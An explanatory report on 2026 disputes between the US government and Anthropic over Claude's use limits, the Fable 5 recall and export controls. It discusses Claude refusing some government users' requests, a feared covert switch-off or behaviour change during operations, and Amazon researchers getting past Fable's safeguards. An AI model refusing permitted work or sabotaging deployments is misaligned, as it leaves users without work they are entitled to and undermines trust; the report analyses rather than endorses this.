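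A contractor could now do business with both Anthropic and the military but could not use Claude for the department's work on covered systems, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit*.

Meanwhile, the government kept using Anthropic's models. The phase-out required the company to keep supplying the military for up to six months, and intelligence analysts still depended on Claude in May. In April, Anthropic briefed senior officials on Mythos and gave government partners access. Lin cited news reports that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, was deploying it. On 17 April, nine days after the government successfully defended the designation in Washington, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together.

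Anthropic treats this as proof that nobody really feared sabotage, and Lin largely agreed. That conclusion goes a little too far. An agency can use Mythos to look for software flaws, check what it finds, and lose little if the model refuses a request. A model inside a command system could do much more harm by failing at the wrong moment. Still, an agency that feared a hostile supplier would be unlikely to want that supplier's best hacking model.

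### The two rulings

Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August. A DC Circuit panel ruled against the company two to one on 25 September, in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length.

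| | Lin, 27 August | DC Circuit majority, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | The § 3252 designation, Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's order to contractors | The § 4713 designation |
| Is a supplier with open limits on use a supply chain risk? | No, the law is about covert acts by an adversary | It can be, because the law does not require a bad motive |
| Less intrusive measures | The department only asserted that there were none | The secretary could make "a clean break" |
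| Notice | Anthropic should have had it beforehand | The need for speed justified later notice, and any error was harmless |
| Reason for the measures | Mainly Anthropic's public criticism | Its refusal of an essential contract term |
| Outcome | Set aside the designation and blocked both orders | Left the designation in force |

The argument over the 2018 law depends on what "manipulate" means. The majority read the word literally and reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to decline some tasks, which can deny the department use of the product. Katsas considered the company's intentions irrelevant, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

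Henderson took the word to mean something underhand because it comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. On her reading, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes.

The majority's reading fits the definition's wording but makes the definition very broad. Nearly every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so nearly every developer could qualify. That leaves the duty to consider less intrusive measures as a supplier's main protection, and the majority applied that duty leniently. It accepted that the secretary could exclude Claude altogether because examining each contractor's use of it would have been slow, costly and uncertain.

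The two courts' readings of the statutes are compatible. The DC Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower § 3252 and held only that the 2018 law is broader.

Lin and the Anthropic panel disagree more about notice. Lin relied on a DC Circuit decision of 18 August about Hesai, which the government had labelled a "Chinese military company". The court in that case refused to presume that hearing from the company first would have made no difference. Five weeks later the Anthropic panel found that any error was harmless, because Anthropic had received the department's supporting materials on 19 March, replied, and failed to change Hegseth's mind by 3 June. But a secretary is harder to persuade after publicly announcing a "final" decision than while still deciding.

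### Could Anthropic have switched Claude off?

Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, but the evidence before Lin did not support this. Anthropic cannot access a model once it is running on the department's systems, and cannot see what staff ask it. A deployed model does not change by itself. To replace it, Anthropic has to train a new one, which the department and its cloud suppliers test before approving it. The government offered no evidence against this account, and by the summer it was no longer pressing the claim.

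The department's better argument was that Anthropic could train its own moral and policy views into the next model without telling anyone, and that the department could not avoid the next model for ever. The DC Circuit majority agreed, writing that the military can't rely on AI systems "trapped in amber". It also noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). One such case was at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. Lin found that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

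Testing reduces this risk but can't remove it. A model that wrongly refused one request in 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of answering all 3,000 prompts in a test (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). If staff sent it 100,000 requests a month, it would wrongly refuse about 100. The department is right to worry about that, but the same calculation applies to any company's model. The government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models.

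Anthropic stood out because it had said openly which uses it objected to. The department could see this as a reason for distrust, since the company had a motive to interfere. The department could also conclude that a company willing to lose a contract over its limits had little need to enforce them in secret. Lin found no articulable basis for expecting sabotage, and nothing in the published evidence suggests that Anthropic was planning any.

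### The refusal or the criticism?

The government may not punish a company for its opinions. To prove retaliation under the First Amendment, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial reason for the response. The government could still win by showing that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

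Lin found the motive in officials' own words. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk grew when the company became increasingly hostile "through the press". The department had worked under the same two limits for two years, and Lin found no mention of a supply chain risk in the record before the argument became public. Trump and Hegseth acted the day after Amodei publicly refused.

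The government replied that a silent refusal would have carried the same risk, and that it would not have kept negotiating if speech had been the problem. The DC Circuit majority accepted that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety was protected speech, but found that the department had acted because the company rejected a contract term, not because it supported more regulation. Even the April order, which Henderson joined, cited Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

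The findings conflict less than they appear to. The majority ruled out Anthropic's support for regulation as the motive, while Lin relied mainly on its criticism of the department during the negotiation. The courts also reviewed different measures. A refused term might well explain why a customer removes a product from its own systems, but it doesn't explain an order to stop every military contractor from dealing with the supplier. The findings do conflict over the two designations, which have similar effects and rest largely on the same memo. Lin called the one she reviewed retaliation, while the majority called the other a legitimate response to a refused term.

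The department's supporters think Lin missed the practical problem. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer agreed that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thought Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses (*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, 2026). Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that weighing such risks is a job for the president and the secretary.

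That is a strong argument for letting the department stop using Claude, which Anthropic never contested. It is a weaker defence of the haste, since a department that allows 180 days for removal could probably have waited a week for the company's reply. It doesn't justify the order to contractors at all.

### What remains in force

A software firm could be using Claude in a command system it sells to the army, a scheduling tool it sells to the Department of Veterans Affairs, and an AI assistant in its own accounts office.

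| Where the firm uses Claude | § 3252 designation | § 4713 designation | Trump's order to agencies | Hegseth's order to contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army command system | Barred | Barred | Barred after the phase-out | Barred |
| Veterans Affairs tool | Allowed | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Accounts office | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Status after the rulings | Set aside | In force | Blocked | Set aside and blocked |

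The firm therefore has to keep Claude out of the army system but may use it elsewhere. Some uses are harder to classify. For example, if its engineers used Claude to help write code for the army, the finished product may contain no Anthropic software but still depend on Anthropic's work. Trade associations told Lin that their members had no clear guidance on such cases.

Anthropic asked the DC Circuit on 13 October to rehear its case, preferably before the full court. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors with no need to show hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).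 Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

The government appealed Lin's temporary order in April, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the DC Circuit ruled. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED expected years of appeals over the two final rulings. A contractor planning next year's products should assume that the § 4713 designation will stay.

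### Declining, excluding and penalising

A government that can't agree terms with a supplier can decline to buy, exclude the supplier from its systems, or penalise the supplier's other business. The courts have treated these three responses very differently.

The government's safest legal response is to decline to buy from the company. Judge Lin wrote that the department is free to choose its AI supplier, and her order lets agencies lawfully end their contracts with Anthropic. But she thought it was already settled law that ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would violate the First Amendment. When she asked about this at the hearing, the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

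The best reason for having a power to exclude a company is that declining to buy from it does not stop subcontractors from using its products. The department can stop buying Claude and still receive it inside another firm's product. It could ask each main contractor to use a different model, but it would first have to find out where Claude was being used. An exclusion under the 2018 law covers all of the department's contractors at once, but the department then loses even the uses nobody disagreed about, such as summarising reports.

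Lin pointed to ordinary procurement rules as another way to deal with subcontractors. Contractors generally may not give a subcontract above $45,000 to a company the government has suspended or debarred. The usual procedures give a company more protection before it loses work, but the rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, so it might not have kept Claude out. The law blog Notice & Comment likewise contrasted winding down a relationship through ordinary procurement with invoking the rarely used 2018 law.

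Penalising a supplier's other business has the least legal support. The order Hegseth posted would have made a defence contractor choose between military work and doing business with Anthropic, even if it used Anthropic's products only in its accounts office. The government argued that the order had no legal effect because Hegseth lacked the authority to issue it. Lin replied that the department could still enforce it by quietly denying new contracts to firms that ignored it.

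Such an order works even if contractors see only a small risk in ignoring it. Suppose a contractor makes $20 million a year in profit from defence work, and using Claude instead of the next best model is worth $200,000 a year to it. Dropping Claude makes sense if the contractor thinks it has more than a 1% chance of losing the defence work by keeping Claude. The figures are invented, but many contractors depend on the military far more than on any one AI product. An official can therefore do a lot of damage with an order that no court would uphold, at least until a court blocks it.

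Trump's order also applied to civilian agencies, so it reached well beyond the military's own systems. Lin blocked it as retaliation and because Anthropic had no chance to respond, but she rejected the separate claim that the president had no authority to give it. A later president might therefore issue a similar order after notifying the company and without insulting it.

### Effects on sales, users and other companies

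Anthropic has described large losses, but most of the figures are its own forecasts. More than 100 business customers told it they were worried about the measures. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic told Lin that if all the measures stood, it would lose 50% to 100% of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and its total 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars. Reuters reported in September that Anthropic put the business lost because of the designation in the billions.

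The government pointed to Anthropic's rising valuation and to reports from April and June that its revenue was growing. Lin gave this little weight because she had blocked the measures in March, but the § 4713 designation stayed in force throughout. The growth therefore suggests that Anthropic could survive exclusion from defence systems, and that the wider orders were the greater threat. It can't show how much faster the company would have grown without the designation.

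Some government users lost Claude for a time and others kept it. Lin found that nine agencies, including the Defense Department, had unlawfully ordered an end to its use, while five more had taken only interim steps. One of those five, the Department of Health and Human Services, announced in early March that it would disable Claude but still depended on it in October. Defence users fared worse and had to move to other models.

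Other contractors had to check their own products. The trade associations reported terminated contracts and frozen partnerships, and said some members had to re-engineer products they sold to the government. Their members also feared similar treatment. *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, one of the groups that supported Anthropic in court, was still concerned after the September ruling. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities, although their employers stood to gain from its exclusion.

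It is less clear whether the designation changed the terms other companies accepted. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk a designation too. By the summer, eight companies had accepted the department's standard for classified networks, which fits her warning. But xAI had reportedly agreed to allow any lawful use before the designation, and Hegseth told Amodei in February that other suppliers had never objected.

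OpenAI is a partial counterexample. It announced an agreement within hours of the orders against Anthropic, with limits tied mostly to existing law and policy. Amodei told staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater". Even if those limits are weak, the department accepted them in writing in the same week that it designated Anthropic.

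## When the government compels a company

The measures against Anthropic in February and March 2026 mainly affected what the government and its contractors could buy. In June the Commerce Department cut off everyone's access to two of the company's models, even though the new executive order provided for a voluntary process and Anthropic had let the government test the models' safeguards before launch.

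### Three days on sale

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 is for the general public and has strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and the company's own staff had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. A source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that Anthropic had told officials about the planned release several times and nobody had objected. Anthropic says it had explicit approval, but officials complained in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026)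 that it had failed to "honor" the June executive order. Both sides may be sincere, because a voluntary test doesn't have to end in a decision, and if one office was happy with the launch, that did not bind the others.

The launch unravelled within about a day:

- On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, told officials that its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.
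- Early on Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. Axios first described this as a request to pause the release, but its fuller account puts these talks three days after the launch.
- At 1 pm, according to an Anthropic source, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. It cited a national security threat but gave no details.
- At 5:21 pm Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, including foreigners in the United States and its own foreign employees.
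- By about 10 pm, users had lost access to Fable.

The letter was formally about foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. Lutnick seems to have wanted this. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei called him that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

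The two sides disagree about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said it made a cyber weapon operable and that Amodei had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks. Several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the one working demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked questions ordinary defenders would ask.

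Anthropic ran those comparisons itself, and the government has not published its own tests. Still, the public evidence suggests the flaw was minor, and denying foreigners an ability they can get from a Chinese model protects very little. Officials may have feared that one gap in the safeguards would lead to a larger one. They also had less reason than Anthropic to worry about a mistaken recall, because the company would suffer most of the harm.

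### The terms for lifting the controls

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to show that it had already solved the problem. CAISI and the NSA told the company that its changes weren't good enough, a US official told Axios, and the heads of various agencies approved the later fixes one by one. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria the company had to meet and who would decide.

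Lutnick partly relaxed the controls on 26 June. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that his letter let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, and that he could change the list at any time. Fable 5 stayed offline. Under the executive order, the developer and the government choose trusted partners together, but Lutnick now had the final say on who could have Mythos 5.

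Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In the letter, which Reuters saw, he wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. DW reports that the company also promised to detect and address security risks proactively. The department reserved the right to require a licence again if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments.

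Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail on what the company offered:

- earlier government access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff helping the testers;
- quick notice of significant jailbreaks;
- computing power for government research;
- work on a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

The company also trained a filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The added security inconveniences programmers, because the filter also blocks more of their harmless requests.

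Much of this resembles the earlier testing agreements, and Anthropic presents it partly as a continuation of them. But while a company can leave a memorandum of understanding and lose little except goodwill, Anthropic may again lose the right to serve foreign users if it abandons the June commitments. In June, losing that right meant losing all of its users.

### The legal authority and its weaknesses

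Lutnick's letter of 12 June relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

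Lawyers call such a notice an "is-informed" letter. It is private and takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but it had never used one so broadly.

The weakest part of the legal case is the idea that using a model is an export. A user in Canada sends a question and gets an answer, while the model's parameters stay on the company's servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the department's export control agency, advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this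 power.

The department could argue that access lets a rival slowly take the technology itself by training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on this argument. The rules on releasing software to foreigners in the United States cover source code, which programmers write. They exclude object code, which computers run, even though engineers can laboriously work back from it to the source code.

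*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) offers the government a better argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might be a controlled export. But this argument would justify blocking only dangerous answers. To bar foreigners from every answer, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters didn't work, which was the point the two sides disputed.

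The letter also used a rule about military intelligence in a few named countries to restrict every foreigner, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented. The members of Congress asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that this kind of letter didn't need one.

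No court ruled on any of this, so the department can try the same legal theory again. Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, as Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) confirms.

The government could instead publish a rule that applies to every developer. In November the Bureau of Industry and Security did this for a related problem, overseas data centres that rent out advanced chips to companies from China and some other countries. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on publication and gave the public 60 days to comment, so a general rule need not wait for comments before it applies. But drafting a rule takes much longer than writing a letter, and a government that fears an attack this week will send a letter.

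### The Defense Production Act

Export controls can stop a company from selling. The Defense Production Act of 1950 can make it sell. The act has three main powers:

- **Priority orders.** The president can require a company to accept an order needed for national defence and fill it before other orders.
- **Incentives.** The government can use purchases, loans and similar support to expand production.
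- **Information.** The government can require companies to answer questions about their industry, by subpoena if necessary.

Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them from time to time.

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act's information power to make developers report safety tests to the Commerce Department. The order covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Boak (2024) noted in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* that the companies did not yet have to meet a common standard for the tests. A developer could therefore comply by reporting the results of weak tests.

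Carrying out Hegseth's February 2026 threat to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions would have required a priority order and a more ambitious reading of the law. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier refuse such an order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold a version of Claude for fully autonomous weapons and that its limits on use were regular terms. The government could have replied that Claude is the same product with or without those limits, and that Congress passed the act to put defence needs ahead of a seller's preferences.

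The government's argument is fairly strong if removing a limit only means deleting a contract clause, but much weaker if Anthropic would have to retrain the model, because the government would then be ordering a new product. Hegseth chose the supply chain risk designation instead, so no judge had to decide the question.

### How a threat changes what a company signs

Suppose the government asks a developer to sign an agreement that would cost the developer $30 million in delays and staff time, and offers testing help worth $10 million in return. The developer would lose $20 million by signing, so it declines.

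Now suppose officials can also order the model off the market, which would cost the developer $200 million. If the developer thinks they will do so with probability p when it refuses, refusing has an expected cost of $200 million × p. Signing is cheaper once p is above 10%. More generally, the developer will accept any agreement that costs it less than $10 million + $200 million × p:

| Chance of an order after a refusal | Most the developer will accept |
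|---|---|
| 0% | $10 million |
| 5% | $20 million |
| 10% | $30 million |
| 25% | $60 million |
| 50% | $110 million |

The figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Officials get the agreement without issuing an order, and to outsiders the company appears to have signed voluntarily.

An order of doubtful legality can work nearly as well as a clearly lawful one. The $200 million might be the cost of 20 days offline at $10 million a day. A developer certain to win in court on the twentieth day would still lose that money unless it could recover it afterwards. Doubts about the legality of the June directive therefore protect a company only if a court can act within a few days.

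The threat also has to be believable, and carrying it out also harms the government's own interests. In June, the US government cut off its allies and American businesses along with everyone else. Because officials had done that once, they didn't need to spell out the threat to the next company.

The White House's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). OpenAI described its limited release as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's case, according to Fortune (2026). But Sam Altman went further than that public statement in a staff memo, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", The Information reported. Lutnick reportedly called Altman to warn against a public release without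 approval, according to Tom's Hardware.

OpenAI may not have acted only out of fear. After the launch, Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" following talks with the administration, and he called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026). Some of those changes may have made the model safer. However, Altman has good reason to praise these officials because he needs them to approve OpenAI's next model.

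The executive order is voluntary, but at the July hearing Kessler openly warned developers against ignoring it. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward, he replied that companies now knew his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the order.

### When a threat makes companies disclose less

The same threat can make a company more honest or more secretive. Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its safeguards, and reporting it to the government would bring technical help worth $5 million. A reported flaw leads to an order with probability q. A concealed flaw comes to light and leads to an order with probability h. If an order again costs $200 million, reporting pays when:

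5 > 200 × (q − h)

If h is 10%, the developer should report the flaw as long as q is below 12.5%. A harsher penalty encourages reporting if concealment is riskier (h is greater than q) and silence if reporting is riskier. A government that wants companies to report flaws therefore has to treat those that do more gently than those that hide them, and companies have to believe that it will.

Before the June recall, Anthropic had said publicly that its first Mythos model was too dangerous for broad release, and critics thought this statement had given the government its case. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote, "They wrote the legal predicate themselves and called it a brand" (quoted in Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Another developer might conclude that it should say less about what its models can do. It might also let fewer partners test them, since the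 report that set off the recall came from one of Anthropic's partners.

Officials, however, said they acted because Anthropic dismissed Amazon's report. One source told Axios that the government would never have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access. If that is true, the lesson for other developers is to take reports seriously, and they could be candid without much risk.

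Under the terms for lifting the controls, Anthropic could face a new licence requirement if it breaks its promise to report malicious activity, which makes concealment riskier. But the department can reimpose the requirement if "circumstances change", and an honest report of a new jailbreak might count as a change. Lutnick could remove most of that risk by promising in writing that a flaw the company reports promptly and fixes on an agreed schedule will not lead to an order.

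### Who decided on release

A government controls a release if it can stop the company from putting a finished model on sale or make the company withdraw it later.

| Case | Could the company release over an objection? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reporting under the 2023 order | Yes | Compulsory reporting, with release left to the company |
| Fable 5, 12 to 30 June 2026 | No | Direct control of release |
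| Mythos 5, 26 to 30 June 2026 | Only to listed organisations | Direct control of who could use it |
| GPT-5.6, 26 June to 9 July 2026 | On paper, but with a recent warning of what might follow | Close to direct control |
| Anthropic's models since 30 June 2026 | Yes, until the department requires a licence again | Cooperation, with control in reserve |

Even in June, Anthropic decided what to build, so the state controlled only part of the business. GPT-5.6 is the hardest case. OpenAI agreed to the delay, and nobody has produced an order forbidding the launch. But Politis' *OpenAI to Launch GPT-5.6 on Thursday After US-Requested Delay* cites a report that the Commerce Department "approved" the wider release, which suggests that OpenAI was not free to proceed without approval.

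These cases may become the norm. An administration official told Axios in June that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. Competitors were bound to reach that level before long, and a rule that began with one company would then cover all frontier companies without a vote in Congress.

It is not unusual for a government to hold control in reserve, since most can order a dangerous product off the market. But a car maker facing a recall can usually see the evidence, compare it with a published standard and ask a court to review it. Anthropic received a letter with no details of the danger and had to negotiate its way back.

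### Putting the power into law

Rozenshtein argued that if the federal government wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress should set the standards and the process. Amodei had made a similar request days before the directive, writing that the government should be able to "block or deter deployment" of a model if an outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against political favouritism. The two sides therefore agreed that the state should be able to stop a release, but disagreed about what it should have to prove.

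Anthropic's answer became public on 16 October, when Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) sets out the bill's main terms. Evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic called the wording of that provision "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

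Under this standard, the June directive would almost certainly have failed, because a narrow jailbreak that exposes flaws other models can find is not an imminent catastrophe. But the standard could also block justified action. If testers found a universal jailbreak for a model as capable as Mythos, officials might be unable to show that a disaster was imminent until somebody had started using the jailbreak. Letting officials suspend a release for a few days while a court considers the evidence would solve much of this problem. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft also requires much more proof than the "unacceptable risks" threshold in Amodei's essay.

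The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, would take the decision away from companies altogether. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Systems would have to be tested for those traits, presumably by the new department. The government would only have to show that a system fell within the ban, not that a particular release was dangerous. The bill would give the government direct control over what companies build, which the June directive did not.

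The Remote Access Security Act would change less. It would give BIS clearer authority over foreign use of controlled technology, which would repair the weakest part of the June directive's legal basis. The act formally concerns foreigners, but a developer that can't verify nationality might again have to block Americans too. Companies could reduce that risk by building a way to verify nationality in advance.

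Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the new Congress. Any of these bills would need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto. His administration can already halt a release with a private letter, so he has little reason to sign a law that would make officials prove their case to a judge first.

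## How countries outside the United States secure access

The export controls of June 2026 cut off America's allies as well as its rivals. A British parliamentary committee took them as a warning that foreign powers could remove access to key technologies, according to Times Higher Education's *UK scientists at risk of losing AI access ‘at a whim’* (2026).

A government outside the United States can't order an American developer to supply a model, and it usually buys far less than the US government does. It can still offer the developer something useful, make access a condition of selling in its market, or rely on a supplier at home. Britain has mostly tried to offer developers something useful, the European Union has passed a law, and the French armed forces have signed up a French company.

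### What Britain offers

UK AISI can't require developers to provide their models, so it has to make testing worth their time. It has £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing. An American developer may therefore get more thorough testing from Britain than from the US government's much smaller centre.

The British government has also signed a memorandum of understanding with each of three leading developers. All three are voluntary and not legally binding.

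Anthropic signed first, with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in February 2025. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two would explore how AI could help people use government services online. Anthropic would also continue its research with UK AISI on what models can do and the security risks they pose.

OpenAI's commitments in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) are looser. The two sides "may" set up a new programme to share technical information with UK AISI, and OpenAI may take part in AI Growth Zones, the areas Britain has set aside for data centres.

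Google DeepMind went furthest, promising UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models" in DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months from December 2025. British scientists also get priority access to its research tools, such as AlphaGenome. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement that covers shared data and joint publications, with early work on monitoring the reasoning that models write out.

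Even Google DeepMind did not promise access before release or a minimum time for testing. The British side committed no money and mainly offered help finding places to build and the chance to work with public services.

That chance can be valuable. DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, and Anthropic describes the work as building on its memorandum. A rival might suspect that Anthropic won the work by cooperating with testers, although the choice doesn't show this. The Google DeepMind text deals with the problem best, because it states that taking part will neither help nor harm the company in any competition for contracts.

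Britain also has few AI experts, and the government and the companies compete to hire them. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, came from OpenAI. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a public research funder. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest in a letter to the AI minister (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

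### The American request to go first

On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of American organisations without first giving it to UK AISI. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. But the institute's access had never been complete. In 2024 MPs were already worried by reports that it could not test some models before release, even though developers had agreed to pre-release testing at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023 (Computer Weekly).

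The likely explanation, which Politico reported on 24 September, is that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

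A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". Yet UK AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release earlier that month. Both can be true if American testers had finished with Astra early enough. Under such a policy, Britain's access before release depends on how long American testing takes. If a developer has a model ready two weeks before launch and US agencies take ten days, UK AISI gets four days, or none if the agencies take the full two weeks.

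The request came as the companies were launching several models. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the White House had asked them to withhold from UK AISI three models released on 22 September: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. UK AISI could still study a model on general sale, but too late to influence its launch, and without the developer's help it would have to work with the safeguards on. Losing access to Mythos 5.1 mattered more because that model was not on general sale. UK AISI kept working on models it already had, and on 28 September it published its finding about GPT-6 Astra's attacks in simulations.

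The Trump administration soon reversed its decision, the Telegraph reported on 11 October, so developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change behind the scenes, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). At least one developer then resumed early access, giving UK AISI four days with GPT-6.2 Astra before the November launch.

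Before the reversal, observers drew different lessons from the Mythos 5.1 case. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come" and thought any British strategy that relied on UK AISI for more than two years was unserious. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought it set a worrying precedent for safety because the British institute has more capacity than its American counterpart. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that testing should be mandatory.

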